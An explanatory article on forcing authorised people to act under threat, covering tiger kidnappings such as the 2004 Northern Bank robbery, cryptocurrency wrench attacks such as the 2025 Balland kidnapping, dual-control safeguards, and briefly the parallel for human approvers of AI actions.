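# Physical coercion of people who hold authorization power: tiger kidnappings, crypto wrench attacks and human approvers of AI actions

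## What it means to force someone to use their authority

Physical coercion of people with authorization power is the use or threat of violence to make someone take a protected action that they have the right to take. Authorization power is the ability to make such an action happen by giving consent, a code, a key or a signature. A bank official who can open a vault has it, as does anyone who knows the secret number needed to move cryptocurrency, a kind of money that exists only as entries in a shared public ledger.

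Attackers coerce an authorized person when the security measures would take too much time or skill to defeat. The alarm still accepts the correct code and the safe still opens for the correct employee, but neither device detects that a gang is holding the employee's family elsewhere. IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), a trade article for security managers, calls an employee in this position a human "key" and describes robbers who base their plans on that employee instead of attacking the fences, locks and safes. Better locks may have encouraged this approach. The insurer AXA XL repeats that explanation in *Tiger Kidnappings* (2018), but credits it only to "some" and gives no figures, so it remains a plausible guess.

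### The people involved

Four roles recur in these crimes: the attacker, the person with authorization power, the hostage, and the owner of whatever the attacker wants. In the simplest cases, each role belongs to a different party. RANE's *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006), an analysis by a risk-intelligence firm, describes how armed men in County Tyrone abducted a post office employee's friend and ordered the employee to deliver cash from the post office. The friend had no access to the money and mattered to the gang only as a means of pressure. A relative, colleague or friend whom attackers seize or threaten in order to coerce someone else is called a proxy victim.

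One person often fills several roles. A week or so earlier, also in County Tyrone, armed men had held a businessman's family at home while he fetched money from his own business, so he was both owner and key holder. In Dundalk, in the Irish Republic, a gang held a supermarket manager overnight and drove him to the store in the morning. He was both hostage and key holder, and the gang also held two colleagues when they arrived for work. Someone who keeps cryptocurrency at home and faces robbers alone is owner, key holder and victim.

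The consequences of giving in depend on whether the person being coerced owns the property. An owner who complies gives up their own property, and nobody else has much standing to complain. An employee who complies gives up someone else's, takes part in what looks from the outside like a theft, and has to account for it to their employer and perhaps to the police. But a separate owner, such as a bank, can set rules beforehand about how many people it takes to open the vault, while a private holder has to impose such rules on themselves.

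### Tiger kidnapping

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals hold a hostage to force another person to commit a crime, usually robbing that person's own employer. Robbers used this method at the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004. No statute defines tiger kidnapping. IFSEC Insider notes that police and security staff use the term for a group of offences, prosecutors may charge the participants with conspiracy, and newspapers often call the same events a "raid" or "heist", so the crime is hard to count.

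Definitions of tiger kidnapping vary. The criminologist Synnott (2013), in *Why crime occurs where it does*, treats it as an adaptation of armed robbery in which the gang uses a person who matters to the target, generally a bank manager, as collateral. AXA XL defines it more broadly, to include cases where the attackers seize a valued object instead of a person, or demand a murder or a terrorist attack.

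Tiger kidnapping gets its name from the way gangs watch an employee's movements for some time before they strike, much as a tiger stalks its prey. AXA XL credits British police with the comparison. The term dates from the 1980s, but its meaning took time to settle. A Way with Words' dictionary entry for *tiger kidnapping* quotes a 1999 passage from the *Observer* that applies the term to gangs who abducted migrants and demanded ransom from their families. Few specialists would now call that a tiger kidnapping, so figures for tiger kidnappings in the 1990s may combine two different crimes.

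The first recorded tiger kidnapping is usually dated to 1972. AXA XL gives that date but doesn't say where the crime happened or what the robbers took. RANE describes tiger kidnapping as a variation on the proxy bomb, a tactic of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Members of the Provisional IRA, the paramilitary organization that fought British rule in Northern Ireland, would threaten a person or hold their family to force that person to drive a vehicle bomb to a military target. Some of the drivers worked for the security forces. The two practices plainly share a method, but it is harder to establish that one grew out of the other, because the best-known proxy bombings, which killed six soldiers and a civilian, took place on 24 October 1990, eighteen years after the supposed first tiger kidnapping. The proxy bomb does show that people can be coerced into delivering something other than money.

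### Wrench attack

A wrench attack is the use or threat of force to obtain someone's cryptocurrency or the means of access to it. The term comes from *Security*, a strip in the webcomic xkcd. In one panel, a technically minded man imagines that strong encryption on his computer will defeat any villain. In the other, the villains plan to beat the password out of him with a five-dollar wrench. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier recommended the strip within days, in *xkcd on Cryptanalysis* (2009), as a comic about theoretical and practical code-breaking. *538*, a commentary on the fan-written site explain xkcd, points out that "crypto" in the strip meant cryptography, and that cryptocurrency was only a few months old. The comic's hover text adds that in reality nobody cares about the man's secrets. Cryptocurrency changed that, because a secret could now be worth millions by itself.

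Journalists use the term loosely, for almost any violent attack on a cryptocurrency investor. Legislation contains no definition, and neither did academic work until Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, built one from English and French criminal law. They define a wrench attack as the physical targeting of cryptocurrency owners, by force or by threat of force or harm, with the intention of gaining unlawful possession and ownership of their cryptocurrency. They then break the offence into elements, as a criminal code would:

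- **Property.** The attacker is after cryptocurrency or the means of access to it, which covers keys and passwords as well as the devices that store them.
- **Belonging to another.** The attacker knows that someone else possesses or controls it.
- **Act.** The attacker does something deliberate, such as a burglary, a kidnapping or blackmail.
- **Result.** The victim loses the property permanently or for a prolonged period.
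- **Causation.** The force or the threat is what brought about the loss.
- **Intent.** The attacker means to do all this; nobody commits a wrench attack by accident.

The crime is an attempt if the result is missing, for example because the wallet is empty or the victim refuses or gives a false password. The definition excludes thefts by insiders and attacks on equipment. When the researchers applied it to 147 incidents from news articles, 105 remained.

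The word "owners" in the definition doesn't fit well when attackers seize an owner's father or an employee of a cryptocurrency firm, yet Ordekian and colleagues count ransom demands to relatives and raids on firms among their cases. They also define success inconsistently. Their table of elements classes a case where the attacker gets the key but fails to move the coins as an attempt, while their account of outcomes treats getting the key or the device as success. Anyone who quotes a success rate from such data has to choose between these definitions.

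### Bribery, deception, theft and ransom

Suppose that a cash depot has a safe, that its manager knows the code, and that an outsider wants the money.

In a bribery case, an outsider offers a manager a third of the proceeds, and the manager agrees. The manager wants the plan to work and could have refused, losing only the promised share.

Instead of making an offer, the outsider could deceive the manager by telephone. The outsider poses as head office, announces an early collection and sends two men in uniform, and the manager opens the safe for them. The deception works only while the manager believes it, and one call to the real head office would end it.

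If the outsider instead films the keypad, returns at night and enters the code without the manager, that is theft of a credential. It fails if the code has been changed, and it may fail because of anything else the outsider doesn't know about the building. IFSEC Insider reports that some gangs extracted security details from an employee and then went in alone, and that most of these raids failed, often because the robbers could not switch off the alarm or open the safe.

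In the next case, the outsider seizes the manager's brother and demands the manager's savings. This is ordinary kidnap for ransom, because the family pays with its own money and robs nobody. If the outsider demands the contents of the safe instead, with the same hostage, threat and deadline, the crime is a tiger kidnapping. If the outsider has no hostage and points a gun at the manager, the manager is under the same kind of pressure but is also the person threatened with harm.

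Under coercion, the manager knows what is happening, wants the robbery to fail, and helps it along anyway. Most ordinary safeguards are not designed for someone in this position. Vetting for honesty does little to identify who would give way to save a brother. If head office calls to check, the manager will say that all is well, and changing the code won't help because the manager will supply the new one too.

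Some real cases cross these boundaries. IFSEC Insider includes the "alleged" holding of hostages in its description of tiger kidnapping, because in many British cases of the 1990s the robbers held nobody and only convinced the employee that they did. Those crimes combined coercion with deception. In cryptocurrency cases, ransom and robbery are almost indistinguishable, since the person who can move the money usually owns it. The May 2025 kidnapping in France of the father of a man wealthy from cryptocurrency was both a kidnap for ransom and a wrench attack.

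### Keys, transfers and the two-person rule

A cryptocurrency holder keeps a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who has it transfer the funds. A wallet, which is either software or a small device, stores the key. If the device breaks, the holder can rebuild the key from a recovery phrase, a short list of words. Anyone who finds that phrase written on a sheet of paper can therefore transfer the whole holding.

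Some people leave their keys with an exchange, a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency for its customers. Others hold their own keys, which is called self-custody, and no bank or exchange can block their transfers. *Physical attacks on crypto holders*, by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, compares self-custody to keeping cash in a mattress, except that a robber has to carry cash away, while cryptocurrency can reach an address with no obvious name attached within minutes. A bank can stop or delay a suspicious payment and sometimes recover it, so money that a customer sends under threat is not necessarily lost. But once the network has confirmed a cryptocurrency transfer, usually nobody can reverse it.

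The traditional remedy for relying on one person is dual control, a rule that an action needs two people. RANE argues that where two employees must act together to open a vault, kidnappers have to mount two operations at the same time or choose another target. The counterpart in cryptocurrency is the multi-signature wallet, which needs several keys to move the money. In a "2 of 3" wallet, any two of the three keys are enough. A wallet that needs *m* of *n* keys is safe from an attacker who obtains up to *m* − 1 of them, and its owner can lose up to *n* − *m* without losing the money. A 2 of 3 wallet can therefore withstand one stolen key or one lost key. A 3 of 5 wallet can withstand two, but its owner has more keys to look after.

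That arithmetic leaves out who holds the keys and where they are kept. Keeping two of the three keys in the same house adds very little protection, so Olejnik suggests keeping one elsewhere or with someone trusted. At banks with dual control on a single site, gangs look for an employee who can persuade colleagues to help, according to IFSEC Insider. A colleague who hears that a family's lives depend on it may well use the second key without being threatened. Two people who would yield to the same threat provide much less than twice the protection of one. The article therefore favors putting the second person somewhere else, with an agreed procedure for signaling duress.

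### People who approve the actions of AI systems

The same arrangement arises wherever an AI system, or the company operating it, needs a person (the approver) to consent before an action goes ahead. This consent is meant as a safeguard, but like a vault code, it looks the same whether the person gave it freely or under threat. If only a few people can give it, an attacker has only a few people to consider. Bank staff and cryptocurrency holders have faced this kind of pressure for years, and police, courts and researchers have recorded what happened to them. How much of that experience applies to approvers depends on what an attacker could gain from a single approval, whether anyone could undo the action, and how many other people would have to agree.

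## Tiger kidnapping: how bank staff are forced to rob their employer

Neither police force on the island of Ireland had a category for tiger kidnapping when Synnott asked for their files, so Synnott had to decide which cases counted. The thesis includes only cases with four locations: where the gang abducted somebody, where it held a hostage, where the employee took the money, and where the employee handed it over. Fifty-one cases met this criterion. Each location is also a stage of the crime, at which the gang gains something it needs and takes on a new risk.

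### From abduction to handover

The abduction gives the gang its hold over the employee, but much can go wrong before it. The gang has to learn how the target lives and works, and Synnott points out that flawed information can ruin the plan. According to IFSEC Insider, many gangs give up while they are still watching the target, so the recorded cases are only those that went further. Most of these begin at the employee's home, in the evening or at night. Even then, the gang may find unexpected people in the house, or the people there may not believe the men at the door.

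Holding a hostage allows the gang to let the employee drive to work alone. The employee obeys for the next several hours without a gun pointed at them because they know a relative will suffer if the plan goes wrong. However, the gang has to guard frightened people all night and often for much of the following day. During that time, the hostages may escape, or a friend or employer may wonder where they are.

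Gangs in the Republic of Ireland always moved their hostages to another place, while many of those in Northern Ireland held them in their own homes. Synnott attributes this to paramilitary training, suggesting that robbers used to controlling captives feel less need to leave the victim's neighborhood. That is plausible, but Synnott had hardly any convictions to draw on and inferred the robbers' background from police statements and government reports. The Northern Bank robbers, whom police believed to be paramilitaries, used both methods in one night.

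During the robbery, the employee's pass opens the door and colleagues recognize the employee, so the robbers can stay away from the guards and cameras. This is also when the robbers have the least control, because they rely on the employee to stay composed, on colleagues to notice nothing or agree to help, and on the vault to open for that person at that hour. Some gangs have sent the employee in with a photograph of the hostages at gunpoint to show any colleague who needs persuading.

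At the handover, one of the robbers has to collect the money without knowing whom the employee has told. Synnott considers this the most useful stage for investigators because the employee, the robbers and the cash are all in one place. But the police can use that opportunity only if somebody has called them, and the gang is holding a hostage to prevent that.

### The Northern Bank, December 2004

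The Northern Bank kept its main store of cash in an underground vault at its headquarters in central Belfast. The vault took in money from businesses and supplied 95 branches and hundreds of cash machines, and it was unusually full in the week before Christmas, according to Associated Press' *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*. It was under dual control, with two employees on each shift, a manager and a supervisor, holding the keys. A commentator quoted in the Sun Journal believed that the vault also had two sets of combinations, so that no one person knew enough to open it.

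An assistant manager and a junior colleague, Chris Ward, were the key holders for the late shift on Monday 20 December 2004. Most of what the public knows about the robbery comes from Ward's trial in 2008. Prosecutors accused him of being the gang's inside man but then decided to offer no more evidence, and the judge acquitted him, as 4NI's *Northern Bank Trial Collapses* (2008) records. The two sides argued about whether Ward had acted willingly, but they disagreed much less about what he and his colleague had done, most of which the bank's cameras had recorded.

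At about ten on the Sunday evening, a group of men took over the house where Ward was with his parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend. They told the family that they were armed and that nobody would get hurt if everyone obeyed. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* gives the prosecution's account of the next 24 hours. Some of the men left with Ward. The others let the family cook, make tea and go to bed, but not go out, and had them contact anyone who might miss them on the Monday.

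The same evening, other men dressed as police officers got into the assistant manager's house by saying there had been an accident in the family. They put a gun to his head, tied up the couple and drove his wife away. They said they would kill her if he disobeyed. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife* reports that he told the court they had repeated through the night that they would "damage her beyond repair", and that he had believed them completely. The gang knew he had attended a lecture about kidnapping the week before, and told him to forget it. The men who had taken Ward then brought him to the same house, where the gang told both key holders what to do.

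**Monday at work.** The two men went to work separately and unescorted, with mobile phones from the gang and orders to behave normally. They spent the afternoon among colleagues, any of whom could have called the police. Ward left the building a couple of times, once to collect a Christmas present from a jeweller's, and came back. The prosecutor suggested that this was surprising behavior for someone under pressure, though a person ordered by a gang to act normally might do much the same. The assistant manager was apart from his wife for nearly 24 hours and could not find out where she was, so calling for help would have risked her life.

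He later testified that he had sent staff home early so that he and Ward could empty the vault, according to the Irish Examiner's *Northern Bank staff sent home ahead of robbery, court hears*. The gang first asked for a small sum. At 6.19pm the cameras recorded Ward walking out with a sports bag containing about £1 million in banknotes (some reports say £1.2 million). He gave the money to a man at a bus stop and was back in the building nine minutes later.

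Prosecutors said the gang wanted this delivery as reassurance that everything was going to plan, according to News Sniffer's *26m bank trial shown CCTV footage*. The gang learned that the key holders would carry money out of the building and that no police officers were waiting to arrest whoever collected it. If officers had been waiting, the gang would have lost one man and a bag but would still have had its hostages.

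The gang then sent a van that looked like the ones security firms use for cash deliveries. The two key holders entered the codes that opened an outer steel door and an inner one. According to the detective in charge, no robber went inside, and the gang's men stood at the far end of a conveyor belt while the two employees cleared the vault one container at a time. This account fits the camera footage shown in court better than Crime+Investigation's *Northern Bank Robbery*, in which the robbers pack the crates themselves. The footage shows the assistant manager and Ward loading boxes of new notes into a lift and later struggling with two large steel cages, which prosecutors said were full of used notes. The van left with one load and returned for another.

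A security guard was watching the camera screens the whole time, according to The Irish Times' *Pensioner on duty during Northern Bank raid*. Outside, two shoppers thought the men beside the van looked suspicious and told a traffic warden, who informed the police. Two constables arrived at 8.18pm, just after the van had left for the last time. They saw nothing wrong and continued their patrol.

The guard and the constables are hard to blame, although a senior official of the bank conceded that its security had not been effective that day. Moving cash from the vault to a van was routine work there, and the two people doing it were authorized to do so. There were no intruders for the guard to notice, and the cameras could not show the van's destination, which was the only sign of a robbery.

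**The alarm.** Once the van had gone, the two men drove to Ward's house, where the assistant manager expected to find his wife, but she wasn't there. The gang members guarding Ward's family left at 10.15pm and ordered everyone not to contact the police until 11. At around that time the assistant manager's wife, who was suffering from hypothermia, raised the alarm from a house near the forest where the gang had abandoned her. Synnott's four stages don't include the hostages' release, but delaying it gave the gang about three hours in which nobody was looking for the van. Nearly four years later the assistant manager told the court that the robbery had had a devastating effect on the couple's lives, The Irish Times reported.

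Within two days of the Northern Bank robbery, police had raised their estimate of the loss to more than £22 million. The figure later rose to £26.5 million, making it the biggest bank robbery in British history at the time. Much of the money was hard to spend because it was in new notes of the bank's own design, and the bank soon announced that it would replace its notes with ones in a different color. Paul Murphy, then Northern Ireland Secretary, told Parliament that this would greatly reduce the robbery's value to the robbers (Murphy 2005, *Statement by Paul Murphy on the Northern Bank robbery*).

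The chief constable blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it. The Irish Times' *International Monitoring Commission* reports that the commission that monitored paramilitary groups for the British and Irish governments also blamed the IRA.

### What the two-person rule achieved

RANE argued for dual control on the grounds that kidnappers would have to run two operations at once or find another target. The Belfast gang ran two at once. The Sun Journal's commentator estimated that this took more than a dozen people, with at least four guarding each family. But even split equally among twenty robbers, the £26.5 million came to more than £1.3 million each, at least until the bank cancelled its notes. Having to seize a second family may well deter a gang from going after a supermarket's weekend takings, but when a vault holds tens of millions, it only adds to the gang's expenses.

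The two key holders were also easy to identify. Ward's lawyer told the court that their names were on a rota pinned up inside the cash centre, where 35 or 40 staff could see it, as could cleaners, security guards and a delivery firm's workers. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told* lists other faults the lawyer alleged, including an entrance alarm that had never been activated and a panic button that was not connected. These faults may have mattered less than they seem to, because both men said they believed that pressing a panic button could get a member of their family killed.

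### Tonbridge, 2006: force inside the building

The Northern Bank gang did nothing that other staff would notice, but the gang that robbed the Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, Kent, fourteen months later used open force once inside. On the evening of 21 February 2006, two men posing as police officers stopped the depot manager on his way home. Others went to his house and told his wife he had been in an accident. On the way to the car, she realized something was wrong and screamed, and the men forced her in at gunpoint.

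In the early hours the gang took the whole family to the depot, where the manager helped the robbers get in. With a robber in police uniform beside him, he told his colleagues, "Do whatever the bloke says, he's got my wife and child." The robbers tied up 14 workers, loaded a lorry and left 66 minutes after they started, according to Judd (2008), in *Five men convicted of £53m heist*. They took almost £53 million and left about £154 million behind because the lorry was full. The manager did not call the police at once because he feared that the robbers might come back. He raised the alarm half an hour after they left, when his child squeezed out of the cage where the gang had locked the hostages.

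A jury convicted five men in January 2008 of conspiring to kidnap, to rob and to possess firearms. Four received indeterminate sentences, with a minimum of 15 years less the time already spent in custody. The fifth, Emir Hysenaj, who had taken a job at the depot and secretly filmed it for the gang, received 20 years, KentOnline reported. Courts eventually jailed seven men. Police recovered about £21 million. Kent Police said in February 2026 that more than £30 million was still missing and that the investigation remained open.

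Most of the Securitas robbers were brought to justice, unlike most of the Northern Bank robbers. The evidence that Judd describes doesn't suggest that this was because they went inside the depot, in front of 14 witnesses. They wore masks and elaborate disguises, and were hurt in court by the testimony of the make-up artist who had made the disguises and by traces such as one man's DNA on a stash of £8.6 million. A gang that had never entered the depot could have made the same mistakes.

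### Dublin, 2009: colleagues who agreed to help

The Bank of Ireland robbers took only one household hostage and did not need an armed entry to the bank. On the night of 26 February 2009, six armed men took over a house in County Kildare and held a bank employee there with his girlfriend and family members. In the morning they drove the other hostages to a different county. They sent the employee to his branch in central Dublin with a mobile phone and a photograph of the hostages being held at gunpoint.

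According to Synnott, the employee used the photograph to convince his colleagues that the threat was real, and they helped him get to the money. He carried it out to his car in four large laundry bags. The gang phoned to tell him where to take it, met him at a railway station and drove off in his car with the cash. He then went to the nearest police station, where the police first learned of the robbery. The hostages freed themselves about an hour after the robbery.

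Synnott puts the loss at more than €7 million, and a court later heard it was €7.66 million. The Irish Examiner's *Man jailed for holding cash from tiger kidnap* reports that one man was jailed after police caught him with €1.7 million of the money. He had pleaded guilty to handling stolen cash, a much less serious crime than kidnapping or robbery.

The two key holders in Belfast kept the secret from everyone around them, but in Dublin several employees knew that a robbery was under way, and the police still heard nothing until the money had gone. The gang had not taken the families of the colleagues who helped. These colleagues seem to have done so because a coworker was in terrible trouble and the money belonged only to the bank. A second person is a good check on an employee who wants to steal, because the second person has every reason to refuse, but that reason largely disappears when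 the employee is holding a photograph of his girlfriend with a gun pointed at her. Synnott doesn't give the colleagues' own accounts, so it is hard to say whether any of them hesitated, or what the bank had told its staff to do in this situation.

### Why the code is not enough

An IFSEC Insider article presenting the views of the security consultancy Control Risks describes gangs that forced an employee to explain the alarm and the safe, then tried to do the rest alone. Most of these gangs failed.

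A frightened person may misremember a code or give a false one, and the gang can't test it until they reach the keypad. Someone who has opened the building every morning for years may also leave out a step without noticing when describing how to do it.

But the three robberies suggest that much of what the employee contributes is access and colleagues' cooperation rather than information. The assistant manager in Belfast could send his staff home early, which a stranger with every code in the building could not have done. The Dublin employee could ask his colleagues for help and get it. Tonbridge is the clearest example because the gang already knew so much. It had plans of the depot, film of the interior and an insider who had worked there for about two months, but it still kidnapped the manager, who could get the robbers through the door and persuade the night shift to do as they said.

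The Control Risks observation is weak evidence by itself. It rests on "several" cases, with no count of how many failed, and the gangs that went in alone may have been less competent and might have failed even with the employee beside them. Still, it agrees with what the better-documented gangs chose to do.

This also helps explain why gangs take hostages. The employee has to walk into the bank and carry on as usual, so the gang must release the person best placed to stop the robbery and needs a way to control that person from a distance. If the gang needed only a code, it could hold the employee until the code had worked.

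### Whether it still happens

It is harder to say how often gangs still rob banks this way. Synnott finished the thesis in 2013, and IFSEC Insider's British figures end in 2006, so neither covers the 2020s. Kent Police's 2026 statement concerns money and suspects from a robbery twenty years earlier. Control Risks predicted in 2008 that the crime would spread from banks to shops and restaurants, where security was weaker, and the robberies of that period already suggested this shift.

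Criminals still seize one person to control another. In May 2025, kidnappers in France took the father of a cryptocurrency investor. A bank employee coerced this way has to go into the bank, past colleagues, and take the employer's money, but the investor could pay the kidnappers from wherever he was.

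## Wrench attacks: how cryptocurrency holders are forced to pay

David Balland is one of the eight founders of Ledger, a French company that makes hardware wallets, devices on which people store their private keys. In the early hours of 21 January 2025, a gang kidnapped him and his wife from their home near Vierzon, in central France, and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from someone else.

### The Balland kidnapping

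The kidnappers immediately took the couple to separate places. They then contacted another of Ledger's founders and demanded a large ransom in cryptocurrency, according to the Paris prosecutor's statement in Sifted's *Ledger founder David Balland released after kidnapping in France* (2025). The prosecutor did not name the founder or give the sum, but ForkLog (2025), citing the newspaper Le Parisien, identifies the founder as Éric Larchevêque and puts the demand at €10 million.

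Because the gang held the couple apart, it would still have one hostage if the police found the other. The police freed Balland the night before they found his wife. DL News' *Ledger co-founder kidnapped and freed in France*, citing Le Monde, reports that the kidnappers sent their messages from a WhatsApp account linked to a Southeast Asian phone number, which they had registered through a service that hides the user's location.

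The gang cut off one of Balland's fingers and sent a video to speed up the payment. Investigators allowed his colleagues to pay part of the ransom, but accounts differ on whether this happened before or after the mutilation. DL News, citing Le Monde, reports that investigators sent one bitcoin, then worth about $105,000, to gain time, and that the gang sent the video because the rest had not arrived. ForkLog reports that the payment came after the mutilation.

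Both versions could be right if there were two payments, a small one in bitcoin and a larger one after the video. Reports about the currency also suggest this. CryptoRank's *David Balland, Ledger co-founder, freed after kidnapping in France* says the ransom was in USDT rather than bitcoin. CryptoRank is a news feed and a weak source, but ForkLog also mentions USDT. If there were two payments, the first did not protect Balland, and violence then got the kidnappers more money from people the police were already advising.

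**Freezing the money.** USDT is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer, Tether, aims to keep each coin worth one US dollar. Tether can block an address so that the coins there cannot move. Balland's kidnappers received the coins in their wallet but could not move them, so nobody had to reverse the payment. The prosecutor said that investigators had traced, frozen and seized almost all of the ransom (Hogg, *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger*, 2025; Bloomberg Law, *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping*, 2025). CryptoRank puts the share at about 95%. After his release, Balland reposted a screenshot that appeared to show 27 failed attempts to move the blocked coins.

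Bitcoin has no issuer that could do the same, so any bitcoin in the ransom would have been much harder to stop unless the gang sent it through an exchange willing to help block it.

On the Wednesday, police stopped a stolen car they suspected was linked to the kidnapping. They arrested the driver and used his phone to locate another phone in Châteauroux, about 45 minutes' drive from Vierzon. The GIGN, an elite unit of the French gendarmerie that had also handled the negotiations, freed Balland there that night. Early on Thursday afternoon, police found his wife tied up in a vehicle at Étampes, south of Paris. She had no physical injuries. *French police rescue kidnapped father of crypto millionaire* (Majumdar, 2025) reports that the head of the GIGN later told reporters more than 200 officers took part in the operation.

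ForkLog reports that the partial payment helped investigators find the gang. In Le Monde's more detailed account, the driver's phone led police to Châteauroux, and the payment mostly gave them time to get there. The authorities had asked journalists not to publish the story until both hostages were safe, but rumors spread on social media, some naming Larchevêque as the victim.

Balland was the hostage, but the gang asked his colleague to authorize a payment. Balland was therefore a proxy victim, like the wife of the assistant manager in Belfast. He had not had an operational role at Ledger since 2021, as Sifted noted in an update to its article, although some newspapers called him a "crypto boss". He was valuable to the kidnappers because he had money-making friends and a public connection with a company worth more than a billion euros, and it hardly mattered whether he could still sign anything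 on its behalf.

The gang may also have wanted Balland's own coins. DL News' *Police arrest suspect in Ledger founder kidnapping case one year after* (2026) describes the mutilation as an attempt to force him "or his acquaintances" to hand over bitcoin. But the demand the prosecutor described went to the other founder, who was free, had a phone and could work with the police. The key holders in Belfast were also out of the gang's sight for hours, but they had to empty the vault that evening and could not offer part of the money and ask for more time.

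Police detained ten people, nine men and a woman aged 20 to 40, most of whom they already knew. They released three without charge. On 24 January the other seven faced charges of conspiracy to kidnap, unlawful detention with torture, and extortion, for which the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. ForkLog reports that the seven told investigators they had only carried out instructions or handled logistics.

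Another suspect, aged 24, had escaped to Spain. The Civil Guard traced him through Valencia, Seville and Cadiz and arrested him in Benalmádena in March 2026, according to The Spanish Eye's *Kidnapper who helped chop a crypto boss's finger off* (2026). A Spanish court began arranging his extradition, and the Civil Guard said that the French authorities had identified and arrested every member of the gang.

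The alleged organizer, Badiss Mohamed Bajjou, was already in prison in Morocco. Police had arrested Bajjou, a French-Moroccan national, in Tangier in June 2025. Al-Monitor's *Suspected mastermind of French crypto kidnappings held in Morocco* (2025) describes him as one of the suspected masterminds of the Balland kidnapping. Morocco does not extradite its own citizens, so it tried him itself. The Tangier Court of Appeal sentenced him to 25 years for offences including kidnapping, detention with torture and attempted murder, and ordered him to pay each victim a million dirhams, according to Yabiladi's *French-Moroccan crypto kidnapping mastermind gets 25 years in Tangier*.

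Yabiladi reports that the conviction covers his role in kidnapping Balland, among others. *10 millions réclamés, une mère menacée d'être décapitée* (Laamoudi, 2026) dates the sentence to 21 May 2026 and describes it more generally, as punishment for several crimes connected with a kidnapping and extortion network. This conviction is the only one the press has reported so far in the Balland case. The people French police arrested remain suspects.

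### Attacks before the recent wave

Attacks of this kind had been happening for at least ten years when the Balland case drew worldwide attention. Ordekian and colleagues, whose definition of a wrench attack appears above, give the best picture of that earlier period. They combined interviews, forum posts and news articles, hoping that each would fill gaps in the others.

The researchers struggled to recruit participants. They wrote to 98 people who had attended an academic security conference and recruited five. Academics and experts they approached separately provided five more. An invitation on Bitcointalk, the largest cryptocurrency forum, drew eight comments but no volunteers. Every victim they interviewed had signed up as an expert and only revealed the attack during the conversation. Six of the ten participants were victims or had a direct connection with one, and together they described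 11 attacks. The victims had reported only two of the attacks to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as cryptocurrency owners, and others doubted that officers would take them seriously.

Forums produced even less. A search of about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums, used by hackers and other offenders, found no wrench attacks. On Bitcointalk, software picked out 672 relevant posts from more than 45 million, but only three contained a victim's own account. In 2014, one Bitcointalk user had called the idea "absurd", asking how an armed attacker would know which house to break into.

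Most of the numbers therefore come from the news. The researchers took cryptocurrency expert Jameson Lopp's list of reported attacks from December 2014 to October 2023 and kept the 105 that met their definition. They sorted these by the main criminal act, although most involved more than one.

| Main act | Europe | Asia | North America | Elsewhere or unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
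| Burglary | 20 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 38 |
| Kidnapping | 8 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Robbery | 4 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 23 |
| Forcible confinement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Murder | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Blackmail | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Domestic economic abuse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In at least 34 of the 38 burglaries, the attackers used physical violence or a weapon, so somebody was usually there. Most of these burglaries were what others would call home invasions. *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), by the security company CertiK, presents home invasion as the development that defines 2026. It may well have become much more common, but attackers were entering homes and forcing people to hand over cryptocurrency long before then. Three of the 38 burglaries were raids on cryptocurrency firms in which the attackers assaulted employees, much as in an ordinary bank robbery.

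In 17 of the 23 robberies, the victim had arranged to meet a stranger to exchange cryptocurrency for cash or the reverse. People often trade this way if they have no bank account or prefer not to give an exchange their identity documents. A robber at such a meeting already knows that the other person has brought cash or a device that can send cryptocurrency. Similarly, one interviewee was robbed in a pub by someone who saw the balance on their phone during a payment, stabbed them and ran off with the phone.

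An attack counts as kidnapping rather than forcible confinement if the attackers move the victim to another place. In two of the murders, people who had lost money in an investment scam killed the scammers. In all three domestic cases, the offenders drugged their victims. One was a son who stole from his father, and the other two robbed short-lived partners they had met on dating apps. The single fraud fits awkwardly into a definition that requires force. The researchers describe this kind of fraud as a trade in which one side refuses to pay and often threatens the other side if it objects.

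In 66 of the 105 attacks, the attackers demanded cryptocurrency, and in 26 of these they would accept only bitcoin. In another 30, they demanded the means of accessing it, such as a private key, a password or the device holding either. The news articles did not record a demand for the remaining nine.

This is a little surprising, because a stolen key gives an attacker everything in the wallet. The key works equally well for anyone, whereas gangs that tried to rob banks with only a code often failed because so much depended on the employee who normally used it. But a frightened person can give the wrong key, or the key to an empty wallet. If the victim makes the transfer instead, the attackers can see on the public ledger whether it has arrived.

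The figures are a useful baseline for the years up to 2023, but they don't include every attack. The ten interviewees described six incidents of blackmail or verbal abuse, twice as many as the researchers found in nine years of worldwide news. News outlets usually report kidnappings but seldom report threats from a former partner, so violent attacks by strangers probably make up a larger share of the news sample than of all attacks.

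### Cases with the holder present and cases with a hostage

In some recent attacks, the person who could pay was in the room with the attackers. In March 2026, attackers got into a couple's home in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt, near Paris, and used violence until the couple transferred about €900,000 in bitcoin. The attackers then left, and when CertiK published its report in July, nobody had announced recovering any of the money.

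In a British case from the same month, attackers used physical force to take a much larger sum, about $24 million, from a cryptocurrency holder who posts online as "Sillytuna". The money was in aEthUSDC, a token that represents dollar-linked coins deposited with a lending service. According to CertiK, the attackers allegedly moved it through several networks and then exchanged it for Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to conceal who is paying whom. If CertiK's account is right, they avoided the mistake of Balland's kidnappers, who had left most of their ransom in a currency that its issuer could block.

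Other gangs have seized a relative as a proxy victim and demanded money from a person somewhere else. On Thursday 1 May 2025, men in ski masks forced the father of a wealthy cryptocurrency entrepreneur into a delivery van in Paris. Only his son could have paid the ransom. Le Parisien reported a demand of between €5 million and €7 million, according to Majumdar, and French media said that the kidnappers had cut off one of the father's fingers. Police raided a house south of Paris that Saturday night and freed him. They detained five people, four in or near the house and one at the wheel of a vehicle that they thought the kidnappers had used, according to Michigan Public's *Kidnappers in France target cryptocurrency entrepreneurs for ransom* (2025).

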